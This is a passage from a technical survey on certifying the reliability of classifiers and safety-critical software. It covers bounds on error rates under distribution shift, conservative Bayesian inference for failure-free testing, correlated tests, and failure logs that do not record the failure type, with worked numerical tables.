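Here D = 0.9 × (2/3 − 1)² + 0.1 × (4 − 1)² = 1, so the bound is 8.2%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages w · ln w, gives a higher bound. In *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) derive a bound from the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the two densities. Computing this bound requires no access to the model's internals, so they could apply it to large image classifiers.

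| Quantity the assessor limits | Value for day and night | Highest operational error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.3 | 30.6% |
| Hellinger distance | 0.26 | 18.1% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.31 | 13.8% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1 | 8.2% |
| Largest importance weight | 4 | 2.4% |

All five rows apply to the same change of use and are calculated as if the measured 0.59% were exact. A higher measured rate never lowers the worst case, so the developers can allow for sampling error by replacing the measured rate with an upper confidence limit. With the 0.8% limit from 10,000 test images, the chi-squared bound becomes 9.7%.

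The chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler bounds do not cover inputs that could never occur in testing. If a new kind of vehicle appears on the road, for example, both divergences are infinite. Total variation and Hellinger distance remain finite, and their bounds allow for the model failing on every such vehicle.

Under these bounds, the extra testing needed is especially large for rare failures, because the square root of a small error rate is much larger than the rate itself. With D = 1, an operational claim of 10^-3 requires an error rate of about 10^-6 on the test profile. Supporting that at 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million failure-free tests, compared with 18,400 if the assessor can use the scale factor of 4. Aigner-Horev and colleagues find the same pattern in training. When a perfect classifier exists, the number of examples needed to reach a worst-case error of ε grows like 1/ε²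 under a chi-squared limit, instead of 1/ε.

### Small changes to every image

A new lens might make every image slightly darker. No operational image would then be identical to a test image, so the total variation distance could be 1 even though people can hardly see the difference. The Wasserstein distance measures how far inputs have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If moving an input by one unit changes the model's loss by at most L, the worst-case average loss within Wasserstein distance ε of the test distribution is at most the measured loss plus L · ε.

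This formula doesn't work for an error rate, because an image's result jumps from correct to wrong and no finite L describes a jump. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) removes the need for L. The method finds the largest increase in loss that a move of each length could cause, then draws the lowest concave curve above those values. Suppose every correctly classified test image is at least 10 units from the nearest image the model would get wrong. The curve then rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over 10 units, so a shift of 0.5 units can add at most 5 percentage points to the error rate. In the worst case, 5% of the images move the full 10 units and the others stay where they are.

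*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) uses a similar argument for distances that penalise long moves more heavily. If the distance is the root mean square of the moves, the same radius of 0.5 allows an increase of only 0.25 points.

The 10 units in this example are the smallest distance for any correctly classified test image, so a single image very close to an error makes the bound useless. The bound is also hard to use with large networks. Weber and colleagues note that computing L exactly is intractable for common types of network, and that bounds based on smoothness are often too high to be informative.

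Wasserstein bounds also work poorly when the mix of conditions changes. If day images have to move 100 units to become night images, moving 30% of them gives a radius of 30. With a margin of 10 units, the bound on the failure probability is above 100%.

### Choosing the radius

None of these formulas supplies the radius, so the assessor has to choose it and defend the choice. *Welfare at Risk* (2025) applies such bounds to the effects of policies. In its simulations, a bound with a radius of zero, which ignores the shift, almost never held after the population changed, however large the sample. The paper recommends a radius about as large as the expected shift, plus a margin for sampling error. This is sensible advice, but the assessor usually doesn't know how large the shift will be.

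Measuring the shift tends to give a radius that is too small. Grouping images into classes can reduce the distance between two profiles but cannot increase it. In the camera example, the distance between the day and night shares is 0.3. If all the night tests came from lit streets and all the night driving is on unlit roads, the distance between the images themselves is 0.4. Training a classifier to separate test images from operational ones can also underestimate the distance. An accuracy of 65% on equal numbers of each proves that the distance is at least 0.3, but a better classifier might reveal a larger one.

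Sampling error alone can require a large Wasserstein radius. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), which audits whether models treat groups of people equally, proves that a suitable radius around the sample gives a valid bound with high probability. But for N data points in d dimensions, Chu puts the radius needed for general data at about N^(−1/d). In 25 dimensions, a low estimate for photographs, halving the radius takes 34 million times as much data. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) reduces the number of dimensions by comparing distributions of a score instead of whole inputs. However, such scores normally depend on the true label, and developers with labelled operational inputs could estimate the error rate directly.

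A larger radius loosens the bound. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers data that switch between regimes, such as market conditions. A certificate that is valid for every plausible future has to cover the least favourable mix of regimes, even if the actual mix never changes. For the camera, allowing the share of night images to reach 40% adds 1.47 percentage points to the bound, even if the share stays at 10%.

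### Failure rates within a class

The class-based bound needs no radius because it assumes that each λ_i stays the same when use changes. Reweighting by class and the Bayesian models for an uncertain profile make the same assumption.

The assumption that λ_i stays the same between testing and operation is doubtful. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) describe software failures as occurring when inputs hit defective regions of the input space. λ_i is therefore the share of class i inputs that fall in these regions, and it changes if use within the class shifts towards or away from them.

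In the chemical study by Tunctürk and colleagues, the harder of the two classes consists of seven substances with at least two hazard statements each, all tested ten times. The weakest model failed in 30 of the 70 runs, which suggests a failure probability of 43%. But it failed every time on three substances and never on the other four. A user who mostly looks up those three would see nearly constant failure, even if the shares of the two classes stayed the same.

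Dividing the classes more finely makes the assumption more plausible, but it can raise the bound and never lowers it. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 clean night tests show rain, while rainy nights make up 16% of operation. Treating rainy nights as a separate class increases the scale factor from 4 to 80 and the 99% bound from 0.18% to 3.7%. Developers who want a low bound therefore have a reason to keep their classes broad.

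Failure-free results can't show whether a class is too broad, because every part of it has an observed error rate of zero. The 20 rainy images without a failure give a 99% upper confidence bound of about 21% on the failure probability, so they would not reveal even a large difference from dry nights.

Assessors can instead allow for changes within a class. If the total variation distance within class i is at most δ_i, then λ_i can rise by at most δ_i, and the overall bound rises by at most Σ p_i δ_i. A distance of 0.05 among night images would add two percentage points to the bound. To support a claim of 10^-3, the distance among night images would have to be below 0.0025, even if the tests showed that the system never fails on the test profile.

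## Conservative Bayesian inference for a fixed operational profile

Even if testers draw every input from the operational profile, a claim of 10^-3 at 95% confidence requires about 3,000 tests without failure. This calculation leaves out whatever else the assessor knows, such as how the developers built the system or how similar systems have performed. Bayesian inference can use such knowledge, but it requires a full prior distribution for λ, which assessors can rarely justify. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only the few beliefs they can justify. The assessor uses the most pessimistic result that any prior compatible with those beliefs gives after the tests.

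### What a convenient prior adds

An analyst without a full prior often picks a standard one. The uniform prior treats all values of λ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior has a density proportional to 1/√(λ(1−λ)), which puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. Both are meant to express ignorance, but each commits the analyst to definite beliefs about λ. Before any test, the probability that λ is below 10^-3 is 0.1% under the uniform prior and 2% under the Jeffreys prior.

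The choice of prior hardly matters when there are many failures. If the roadside camera's classifier makes 59 errors on 10,000 images, the expected value of λ is 0.600% with the uniform prior and 0.595% with the Jeffreys prior. But if a better classifier makes no errors on 10,000 images, the expected values are 0.010% and 0.005%. The first is twice the second, and further failure-free tests would not change that ratio. Reaching 95% confidence that λ is below 10^-3 takes about 2,990 failure-free tests with the uniform prior but only 1,920 with the Jeffreys prior, although nothing known about the classifier justifies choosing one prior over the other.

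Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that assessors who must supply a complete prior distribution add assumptions they have no evidence for. With few or no failures, the conclusion is very sensitive to those assumptions. CBI avoids this by using a set of priors. A set of priors is easier to get right than a single prior but gives weaker conclusions, as *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression* (2025) explains for Bayesian methods of this kind.

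### From a strong belief to an expected failure probability

Some of the reasoning in the licensing of Sizewell B seems to have been that reasonable confidence in a pfd of 10^-4 made it safe to treat the weaker figure of 10^-3 as true. Bishop and colleagues developed the first CBI theorem to find out whether this reasoning is ever justified.

Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that λ is at most 10^-5, and wants to use 10^-3 as the system's failure probability in the safety analysis of the whole plant. The 10^-5 is the engineering goal ε, the failure probability the developers aimed at. The 99% is the prior confidence θ, the assessor's probability before testing that they reached it. The assessor has said nothing about the other 1%, so in the worst case the system always fails there. The expected value of λ, which is also the probability of failure on the next demand, can then be as high as

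θε + (1 − θ) = 0.99 × 10^-5 + 0.01 ≈ 0.01

This is ten times the figure the assessor wanted to use. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so a stricter goal would not help. With a goal of 10^-4, the assessor would have to be 99.91% sure of reaching it before treating 10^-3 as the failure probability.

Testing helps quickly, because a single passed test rules out a system that always fails. After N failure-free tests, the worst prior still puts 99% of the probability at ε, but the other 1% is now at about ε + 1/(N+1). A system with that failure probability could plausibly have passed every test, yet it still raises the expected value. For more than a few tests, the highest expected value is approximately ε + (1−θ)/(2.7 · θ · N).

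| Failure-free tests | Highest expected λ (ε = 10^-5, θ = 0.99) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^-2 |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^-3 |
| 4 | 8.3 × 10^-4 |
| 10 | 3.6 × 10^-4 |
| 100 | 4.7 × 10^-5 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10^-5 |

Four tests are therefore enough to justify 10^-3 as the probability of failure on the next demand, provided the assessor can defend 99% confidence that λ is at most 10^-5. They add almost no confidence that λ itself is below 10^-3. The remaining 1% of probability could all be on a value just above 10^-3, and a system with that λ passes four tests 99.6% of the time, so its probability would still be almost 1% after the tests.

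### The worst prior for a confidence bound

If the assessor needs confidence that λ is below some bound q, the worst prior is different. Zhao and colleagues derive it for an autonomous vehicle whose software and environment stay the same. Their theorem assumes that tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes this assumption.

The assessor again believes with probability θ that λ is at most ε, and wants to claim that λ is at most q, where q is larger than ε. A system passes N independent tests with probability (1−λ)^N. The prior that gives the claim least support follows from two observations:

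- The probability θ lies at or below ε, so all of it supports the claim. Passing the tests adds least to it if λ is as high as the belief allows, which is ε itself.
- The probability 1−θ lies above ε. Any of it between ε and q would support the claim, so in the worst case it all lies above q. It survives the tests best if λ is as low as possible, which is just above q.

The worst prior therefore has only two points, with probability θ at ε and 1−θ at q. (Strictly, the second point is a limit, because λ has to be slightly above q for the claim to be false.) Bayes' rule gives the lowest possible confidence in the claim after N clean tests:

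C = θ(1−ε)^N / [θ(1−ε)^N + (1−θ)(1−q)^N]

Solving for N gives the number of tests required:

N = ln[C(1−θ) / ((1−C)θ)] / ln[(1−ε)/(1−q)]

For small probabilities, the denominator is almost exactly q − ε.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the formula with the fatality rate of human drivers in the United States in 2013, which was 1.09 × 10^-8 per mile. The claim is that the vehicle is at least this safe, and the engineering goal is 100 times lower, so q − ε is 1.079 × 10^-8. For 95% confidence, C/(1−C) is 19. The two cases they compare are:

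- θ = 0.9: N = ln(19/9) / (1.079 × 10^-8) = 0.747 / (1.079 × 10^-8), or 69 million miles without a fatality
- θ = 0.1: N = ln(19 × 9) / (1.079 × 10^-8) = 5.14 / (1.079 × 10^-8), or 476 million miles

The classical method requires ln(20)/(1.09 × 10^-8), or 275 million miles, whatever the assessor believed beforehand. CBI requires the same distance when θ is just under one half, although the classical 95% is a confidence level and the CBI 95% is a posterior probability.

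The same formula works for less demanding systems. The next table shows roughly how many failure-free inputs a classifier with an engineering goal of 10^-4 needs for 95% confidence in each claim.

| Claimed bound q | CBI, θ = 0.9 | CBI, θ = 0.5 | CBI, θ = 0.1 | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 76 | 296 | 517 | 299 |
| 10^-3 | 830 | 3,270 | 5,710 | 2,995 |
| 2 × 10^-4 | 7,500 | 29,400 | 51,400 | 15,000 |
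| 1.1 × 10^-4 | 74,700 | 294,000 | 514,000 | 27,200 |
| 10^-4 | impossible | impossible | impossible | 30,000 |

For a claim of 10^-3 at 95% confidence and θ = 0.9, CBI needs 830 failure-free tests, little more than a quarter of the classical number. But most of the final confidence comes from the prior. A classifier whose failure probability is exactly at the goal passes all 830 tests with probability 92%, and one at 10^-3 passes them with probability 44%. Passing them therefore only about doubles the odds in favour of the claim, from 9:1 to 19:1. If the evidence had justified a θ of only 0.5, the same 830 tests would support 68% confidence. If it had justified 0.95, the assessor could make the claim at 95% confidence without any tests.

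### Why no claim can be stricter than the goal

The number of tests needed grows without limit as the claimed bound approaches the goal ε, because a system with failure probability ε and one with a slightly higher probability produce almost the same test results. For a bound of exactly ε, the guaranteed confidence stays at θ regardless of the amount of testing. For any lower bound it is zero, because the assessor has not said how the probability θ is distributed between 0 and ε. One compatible prior puts all of it exactly at ε, and tests cannot move probability to values that the prior rules out.

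Bishop and colleagues admit that most experts would find this too pessimistic, since a very long run without failure should count as evidence that λ is very low. One remedy is for the assessor to state a second belief, such as 30% confidence that λ is below 10^-5. The guarantee can then approach 10^-5, but people are poor at estimating such small probabilities.

The other remedy is a belief that the system may have no faults. In Bishop and colleagues' example, the assessor is 99% sure that λ is at most 5 × 10^-4. After 1,000 clean tests, the highest expected λ is still slightly above that figure. If the 99% includes a 50% probability that the system is fault-free, the highest expected λ falls to 1.9 × 10^-4. If it includes a 90% probability, the highest expected λ falls to 3.2 × 10^-5. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable with this second kind of belief, because a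 simple design and a formal proof of correctness are direct evidence for it. There is no obvious equivalent evidence for a network that classifies street scenes.

### What one failure does

After a failure, the assessor also needs a lower limit on λ. Zhao and colleagues use 10^-15 per mile for vehicles, because a tyre or engine can fail even if the driving software is perfect. This limit can greatly change the confidence bound after a failure, but has no effect on it while every test passes.

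The probability of exactly one failure in N tests is proportional to λ(1−λ)^(N−1), which is tiny when λ is tiny. The worst-case prior may therefore place the probability mass θ at the lower limit instead of at ε. If a good system would be almost perfect, even one failure is strong evidence that this system is not good.

Suppose the failure probability of the classifier with θ = 0.9 and a goal of 10^-4 has a lower limit of 10^-6. With one failure, CBI requires about 7,660 inputs to support the claim of 10^-3 at 95% confidence, compared with 830 with no failures. The classical method requires about 4,740 with one failure. If the lower limit were 10^-8, CBI would require about 12,250 inputs, and if it were zero, no number of inputs would be enough. An assessor who allows for a lower failure probability therefore needs more tests after a failure, which most people would not expect.

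The gap between CBI and the standard priors grows with the number of failures. In an example with 43 fatalities, Zhao and colleagues find that CBI requires 79 billion miles, about 12 times as many as the uniform prior. They also calculate how many more failure-free tests would restore a claim after a first failure that the developers attribute to bad luck. For claims very close to the goal, this number approaches 1/ε, which is 10,000 inputs for the classifier.

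### Different questions have different worst priors

Assessors sometimes assume that a pessimistic prior is pessimistic for every purpose. Zhao and colleagues show that this can lead to unsafe claims.

For example, suppose the classifier with θ = 0.9 and a goal of 10^-4 has passed 100 tests. The prior that gives the highest expected λ puts the remaining 10% of the probability at a λ of about 0.01. An assessor who reuses this prior to calculate confidence that λ is at most 10^-3 gets 96%, which seems to meet a 95% requirement. But the guaranteed confidence is only 91%, because the remaining 10% could instead lie just above 10^-3, and a classifier with that λ would be much more likely to pass 100 tests than one with a λ of 0.01.

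An assessor can also make the opposite mistake of using the worst prior for the confidence bound to calculate the expected λ. That prior puts the 10% at 10^-3 and gives an expected λ of 1.8 × 10^-4, but the same beliefs and tests allow an expected λ of up to 4.9 × 10^-4, nearly three times as high. The assessor therefore has to decide what to claim before looking for the worst prior.

### Predicting the next demands

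An operator may care most about the probability that the system will complete its next m demands without failing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, find the lowest possible value of this probability. Earlier CBI theorems each solved a particular case, but their theorem allows any number of past failures and lets the assessor divide the possible values of λ into any number of intervals and assign a probability to each. The worst-case prior puts all of each interval's probability at a single point, usually one of the interval's ends.

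If we had 90% confidence before testing that the same classifier's failure probability was at most 10^-4, and it then processes 830 inputs without failure, the probability that it handles the next 1,000 correctly is at least 88%. Further failure-free tests can raise this lower bound only to (1−ε)^m, which is 90.5% for ε = 10^-4 and m = 1,000.

After even one failure, the same two-interval prior guarantees nothing, however many successes there have been. All of the probability θ could be at λ = 0, which the failure rules out. The rest could be arbitrarily close to λ = 1, where the system almost always fails. Such a system would hardly ever produce a long run of successes, but this prior leaves no other possibility once λ = 0 is ruled out.

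Salako and Muhammad argue that a guarantee of zero is not too conservative, because it shows that the assessor's stated beliefs do not exclude the bad case. To get a positive guarantee after a failure, the assessor must give some probability to a middle interval, from y₁ to y₂, in which the system is very reliable but not perfect. The guarantee then rises towards (1−y₂)^m with further successes. If the requirement is higher than this limit, no amount of testing will meet it.

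They also measure how much the uniform prior's answer depends on unstated beliefs. They keep the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three intervals, divided at 10^-6 and 10^-4, but allow any distribution within each interval. The table shows the total number of demands needed for a 99% probability that the next 46 will all succeed.

| Failures so far | Uniform prior | CBI with the same three probabilities |
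|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

The whole difference comes from how the uniform prior spreads probability within the intervals. With more and narrower intervals, the CBI answer would approach the uniform one. However, using CBI does not always produce a tenfold difference like the one in the first row. These intervals imply a 99.99% prior probability that λ is above 10^-4, and an assessor who believed that would hardly consider the system for a safety role.

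The uniform column can also be used to compare two ways of counting demands after a repair. Developers of protection software normally restart the count, which would mean 4,602 new demands. Salako and Muhammad cite an earlier result that it is more conservative to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing. Keeping the record would require 4,627 more demands even if the failure came on the last of 4,602. For a retrained network, the assumption that nothing changed may still be too optimistic.

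### Where the prior confidence could come from

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similar past systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no safety faults. The assessor then reduces that share to allow for doubts about the data, and could raise it again after failure-free simulation.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, explain how such a record allows θ to be interpreted as a frequency. They treat software development as a random draw from all the programs that a process might have produced for a given problem. The probability that a program is perfect is then the share of perfect programs in that population, weighted by how likely the process is to produce each one. Assessors can learn about this probability from the process's earlier products, although they can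 never be certain which of those were perfect, only that some ran for a long time without failing.

This approach needs a lot of evidence from earlier classifiers. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of a team's classifiers meet their goal, the team would need 29 earlier ones that all met it. Checking each against a goal of 10^-4 at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free inputs, or nearly 900,000 in total. The classical method needs only 3,000 failure-free inputs to support a claim of 10^-3 for the new classifier. The earlier classifiers are therefore useful mainly when they have already been in service. It is also unclear which earlier models count as similar, because a new training set can change a network's failures even if the team and its methods stay the same.

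In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) look for evidence in how the network was developed. They divide its failure probability into three parts. The Bayes error is the part that no classifier could avoid, because some inputs have no single correct label. The approximation error arises if no network with the chosen architecture can match the best possible classifier. The estimation error arises if training does not find the best network with that architecture. Good development aims to reduce the last two to zero, so an assessor might have some confidence that λ equals the Bayes error, much as they might have some confidence that conventional software is fault-free.

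They present this as an initial idea, and it is still far from producing a defensible number. Their proposed evidence includes formal proofs of robustness and theoretical limits on a network's error after training. A robustness proof covers only small changes around particular inputs, and the usual theoretical limits assume that operational inputs follow the training distribution. The Bayes error alone can also exceed a strict goal. If one image in 1,000 is equally likely to have either of two labels, even the best classifier will be wrong on about one image in 2,000, which is five times a goal of 10^-4.

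Nobody could defend strong confidence that the roadside camera's classifier meets a goal of 10^-4, because it gets 0.59% of its test images wrong. The vehicle study by Zhao and colleagues instead bases its high θ on a separate safety subsystem without machine learning, such as a monitor that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. Engineers can verify a simple monitor by conventional methods. The prior confidence then applies to the vehicle as a whole, and the network may fail much more often than the goal allows as long as the monitor catches its dangerous failures.

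Whatever the source of θ, the assessor must not count the same evidence twice. If a failure-free run of 830 images helped to justify θ = 0.9, those images cannot also be used as the 830 tests that raise the confidence to 95%.

### The objection that θ is subjective

θ is a matter of opinion, yet it has a large effect on the result. In the classifier example, a claim of 10^-3 needs 830 inputs if θ is 0.9 and 5,710 if it is 0.1. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it hard to state even one or two points of their prior distribution.

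They reply that assessments already depend on expert judgement, though usually nobody states how much. When the Sizewell B regulators accepted 10^-3, it was unclear how confident they were in that figure, or how far the evidence had fallen short of supporting 10^-4. An explicit θ gives other experts a number to challenge. A uniform or Jeffreys prior still involves judgement, because it introduces beliefs that perhaps nobody in the assessment holds. The classical bound needs no prior, but its 95% is how often the method would give a correct bound over repeated testing, not the probability that this particular system meets the bound.

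CBI also makes the judgement easier to defend. A lower θ always gives a lower guaranteed confidence, so the assessor only has to show that θ is at least 0.9. For more complicated sets of beliefs, Salako and Muhammad suggest replacing each exact probability with a range, but leave this to future work.

These replies answer the objection that CBI makes an objective assessment subjective. They are less effective against the risk that developers seeking approval will choose a convenient θ. An independent assessor could set θ, or publish the required number of tests for several values, as in the classifier table. Either way, the assessor should record θ before testing starts, because anyone who knows the results can work out which θ would make the claim succeed.

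## Dependent inputs and incomplete failure records

The 830 failure-free inputs support a claim of 10^-3 for the example classifier only if each input is an independent test. Images from a camera that films the same street many times a second are unlikely to be independent. Once a failure has occurred, the claim can also depend on whether the log records the type of failure and whether the log is accurate.

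### Why inputs repeat

Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) explain in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* why successive lidar and radar measurements on cars tend to fail together. A low sun, a gust of rain or an object that reflects poorly can cause errors in many measurements in a row, usually for a few seconds. General weather conditions last for minutes or hours and change how often such errors occur. The usual formulas for planning test drives do not apply because they assume independent errors at a constant rate.

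Cars also return to the same places. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark for driving models, lie within four metres of a training scene. They trained three camera- or lidar-based models on the original data and again on data from separate areas, then compared the two versions on scenes that neither was trained on. The versions trained on the original data scored 3.4 to 6.1 points higher out of 100. For one model, the gap was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere, so most of the advantage came from memorising places. The higher score may be a fair estimate for a shuttle that keeps to those roads, but not for a car that will drive elsewhere.

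Runs of errors also matter more for safety than isolated ones. Berk and colleagues note that driving functions usually react only to information that is consistent over several measurements. In a simulation of one car following another, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that raising the detection rate for the car ahead reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect. Two detectors with the same failure probability per frame can therefore differ greatly in safety.

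### Counting scenes instead of frames

Suppose a test set has 10,000 frames, 100 from each of 100 independent scenes. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) uses a standard correction from survey statistics, the design effect. It is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate:

1 + (s − 1)ρ

Here s is the number of frames per scene, and ρ is the share of the variance in the results that comes from differences between scenes. If the classifier gets all the frames right or all of them wrong in every scene, ρ is 1. The effective sample size is the total number of frames divided by the design effect. The last column shows the standard error for the roadside camera's measured error rate of 0.59%.

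| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 5,025 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 917 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 198 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.77 |

Developers rarely know ρ precisely, so *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends treating the number of clusters as the main measure of sample size. ρ also depends on the question being asked. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an example in which the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for a threshold at the median but 621 for one at the 95th percentile. For a reliability claim, the relevant correlation is between failures, not between pixels, and it cannot be estimated from a run without failures.

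*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) adds that using the effective sample size in a binomial formula is only a rough approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure probability varies between clusters. If all 10,000 frames pass and ρ is 0.5, the approximation gives a 99% bound of 2.3%, while the beta-binomial model gives 0.9%. The second bound is lower because, under the beta-binomial model, many difficult scenes cause only a few failures, and 100 frames from such a scene would usually include at least one. The 2.3% bound would be right if the classifier instead failed on half the frames in every difficult scene.

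The assessor can avoid choosing a model by counting each scene as one test, which fails if any frame in it fails. After 100 clean scenes, the probability that a scene contains a failure is below 4.5% with 99% confidence. If the scenes are of equal length, the same bound applies to the failure probability per frame, whatever ρ is. With 10,000 clean, independent frames, the bound would have been 0.046%.

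### A model for tests that may be correlated

Scenes may be correlated too, for example if they come from the same week of bad weather. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor be unsure whether tests are independent. They use a 1973 model by Klotz, in which each result can depend on the one before. As well as the overall failure probability λ, it has a parameter r, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. To keep the overall probability at λ, the chance of a failure after a success has to be (1−r)λ/(1−λ). The probability of N tests without failure is then

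(1−λ) · [1 − (1−r)λ/(1−λ)]^(N−1)

If r equals λ, the tests are independent and this reduces to (1−λ)^N. If r is higher, failures come in bursts, with long runs of passes between them. For example, a system with λ = 10^-3 and r = 0.9 fails in bursts of ten on average. It passes 4,602 tests in a row with probability 63%, compared with 1% if the tests are independent. If r is 1, the first result repeats forever, so a system with λ = 10^-4 passes any number of tests with probability 99.99%.

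In the 2022 paper, the assessor has a complete prior for λ but states only two beliefs about dependence: the probability that r is higher than λ (positive dependence) and the probability that r is lower (negative dependence). Conservative Bayesian inference then finds the least favourable prior. For positive dependence, this prior combines r = 1 with a λ above the claimed bound, because such a system is unreliable but almost certain to pass.

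Salako and Zhao apply this to a claim of 10^-4 with three priors for λ, giving positive and negative dependence a probability of 5% each. Confidence at first stays close to the result for independent tests, then peaks and falls towards zero, even though no test fails. With the prior that gives the claim 63% confidence before testing, the worst-case confidence peaks at about 83% after roughly 20,000 tests. After 100,000 tests it is about 65%, whereas assuming independence would give more than 99.9%.

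*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* extends the method to assessors who can state only a prior confidence θ that λ is at most the goal ε. If d is the probability of positive dependence, and d is at most 1−θ, the lowest confidence in a bound q after N clean tests is almost exactly

C = θ(1−ε)^N / [θ(1−ε)^N + (1−θ−d)(1−q)^N + d(1−q)]

The last term does not shrink as testing continues. The next table applies the formula to the classifier with θ = 0.9, a goal of 10^-4 and a claim of 10^-3.

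| Failure-free tests | Independence certain | d = 1% | d = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 830 | 95.0% | 94.4% | 92.0% |
| 4,400 | 99.8% | 98.1% | 92.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 37.8% | 10.8% |

With a doubt of 5%, no amount of testing raises confidence to 95%. More testing eventually lowers confidence because a system exactly at the goal has only a 0.7% chance of passing 50,000 tests, while the perfectly correlated bad system has a 99.9% chance.

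Even a very small doubt about independence can matter. In one of the follow-up's examples, 100,000 failure-free tests give a 99% bound of 4.7 × 10^-5 if the tests are independent. With a 0.35% probability of positive dependence, the bound is 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

### When assuming independence is safe

The independence assumption does little harm when the number of tests is modest and the doubt is small compared with 1−θ, as in the first row of the table. Negative dependence hardly matters in a run without failures. If the system may be free of faults, confidence no longer falls, because a fault-free system would pass any number of tests. With a 70% probability of no faults and a 5% probability of positive dependence, worst-case confidence in a bound of 10^-4 rises towards 93%. But this does not help with a network known to make mistakes.

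A few failures can allow further successes to raise confidence towards certainty, because a system with r = 1 could never produce both a success and a failure, so a record containing both rules it out. This takes many more tests, especially if the failures were consecutive. But if the failures were isolated and the assessor's probability of positive dependence is at least θ, the guaranteed confidence is zero however long testing continues.

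An assessor could also limit r directly. For the classifier in the table, confidence would keep rising if r were certain to stay below 0.9, so that bursts averaged fewer than ten failures. That limit is hard to defend for video frames, since one difficult scene can cause a hundred consecutive failures, but it may be defensible for whole scenes or drives. The model also does not represent an hour of fog or a seasonal pattern, because each result depends only on the previous one and the strength of dependence never changes.

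### False alarms and misses

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study logs that record failures but not their type. Their example is a monitor that checks each manoeuvre an autonomous vehicle plans, and either allows it or intervenes, for instance by braking. Each decision has one of three outcomes: it is correct, it is a false alarm with probability f, or it is a miss with probability m. The failure probability λ is f + m. For n decisions with k₁ false alarms and k₂ misses, the likelihood is

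f^k₁ · m^k₂ · (1−f−m)^(n−k₁−k₂)

If the log shows only the total k, the likelihood is λ^k · (1−λ)^(n−k), which no longer depends on how λ is divided between the two types.

In their synthetic log, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions, with two false alarms, two misses and 49,996 correct decisions. The model treats the decisions as independent, although at ten per second they would cover only 83 minutes of driving. When Salako and Muhammad allow for dependence, confidence again rises and then falls during a run without failures.

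The four theorems cover records with and without failure types, combined with two kinds of lower limit. The assessor may believe that λ can't be below some tiny value, or that neither f nor m can. If there are no failures, all four give the same result. The table shows how many inputs the classifier with θ = 0.9 and a goal of 10^-4 needs for 95% confidence if it fails on exactly one. The lower limit is 10^-6 for λ, or half that for each of f and m.

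| Theorem | Failure type recorded | Lower limit on | Claim of 10^-3 | Claim of 2 × 10^-4 | Claim of 1.1 × 10^-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | λ | 7,660 | 30,400 | 84,200 |
| 2 | No | f and m | 7,660 | 30,400 | 84,200 |
| 3 | Yes | λ | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 4 | Yes | f and m | 9,270 | 67,400 | 614,000 |

Suppose the one failure was a miss. Under the worst prior in Theorem 3, a classifier that meets its goal can fail only through false alarms, so one miss proves that the classifier does not meet its goal, however many successes follow. Theorem 4 rules out m = 0, but it still allows misses to be extremely rare in a classifier that meets its goal, so one miss remains strong evidence that the classifier does not. To use Theorem 4, the assessor needs separate evidence for each limit, such as the error rates of comparable detectors.

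The gap widens for stricter claims. In Salako and Muhammad's example, the goal is 1.09 × 10^-10 and the first failure comes after about 9 × 10^11 successes. Restoring 95% confidence takes about 10^13 further successes if the failure type is known, roughly a thousand times as many as the untyped analysis requires.

### How cautious use of coarse data can be optimistic

Leaving out the failure types may make the confidence too high for the failures that actually occurred, even with the worst prior, because CBI guarantees the lowest confidence only for the evidence and model it is given. For any one prior, the confidence after an untyped record is a weighted average of the confidence after each typed record consistent with it, so the typed record that actually occurred may give a lower confidence than the average.

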